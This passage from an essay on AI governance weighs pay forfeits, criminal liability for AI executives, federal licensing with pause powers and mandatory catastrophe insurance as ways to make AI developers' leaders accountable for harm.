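A forfeit could also make leaders too cautious. Suppose even a careful release has a 10 per cent chance of producing a near miss, and the panel would trace it 80 per cent of the time. A leader with $5bn at stake would lose $400m on average from such a release, so he would refuse any worth less to him than that, even one that fixed a dangerous flaw in the previous model. Some excess caution is worth accepting for releases that might cause a catastrophe, but not for ordinary updates, where the panel would need to return the money if the developer had taken proper care.

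### Prison, licences and insurance

Many critics would rather hold AI executives personally liable in law. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, seeking to hold Altman liable for harm from ChatGPT, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). In September, the state asked the court in the same case to restrict OpenAI's work, Rohrer (2026) reported in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*. Florida wants to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026).

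In October a Republican and a Democratic senator announced a bill that would make the builders and users of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence. In *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, Baker (2026) preferred prosecution to new regulation because he didn't trust the present government's appointees to regulate well. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, pointed instead to the civil and criminal liability that companies already face, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*.

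Prison has one clear advantage over any pay design, because a billionaire has no more years to lose than anyone else. But prosecutors usually have to prove what the executive knew. Dickinson Wright notes that hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, and a company may not have known what its agents were doing. A law that punishes only intentional or knowing conduct also gives executives a reason to avoid learning too much.

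In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) proposed punishing executives who release systems they know to be seriously dangerous, hide problems, underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings. He invests in Anthropic and xAI, so his proposal would expose the leaders of companies he partly owns to punishment. Executives couldn't escape by staying ignorant if they had missed a danger because they underfunded the safety team. The courts would still take years, as they have in the TEPCO case, and they couldn't punish anyone if the harm were total.

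A licence can prevent total harm, because a regulator can refuse permission before a developer trains or releases a model. The Common Dreams article argues that every way of paying for damage afterwards fails when the damage is existential. It calls for a federal licence, with independent testing and a power to pause work regardless of any computing contract. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518bn to computing over the next decade, about 80 per cent of which it can't cancel, so a voluntary pause would be extremely expensive. However, the regulator may know much less than the company, a weakness Shavell identified in safety regulation generally.

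Insurers might know more. LawAI argues that they act as private regulators out of self-interest, since they keep more of their premiums when customers have fewer accidents. If the law requires insurance, insurers can also stop an activity by refusing to cover it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of tankers carrying Iranian oil, which couldn't unload at most major ports once they lost their cover. But as that title suggests, insurers have been backing away from AI.

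*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) therefore recommended a narrow legal requirement that covers only catastrophic risks. Ideally, developers would jointly own a specialised insurer, giving each a reason to inspect the others. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the answer, but his argument fits the nuclear precedent well.

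Pay could still complement these measures, because a regulator may examine a model a few times before its release, while the company's leaders make decisions about it every day. An insurer could require those leaders to bear the first $50m of any loss themselves. A licensing authority could make an outside panel's power to freeze deferred pay a condition of the licence, which would also prevent rivals from refusing to adopt the arrangement. For a model that might kill everyone, however, the licence has to be the main safeguard, because it can stop a leader who sincerely but wrongly believes the model is safe, even if he has staked his whole fortune on it.
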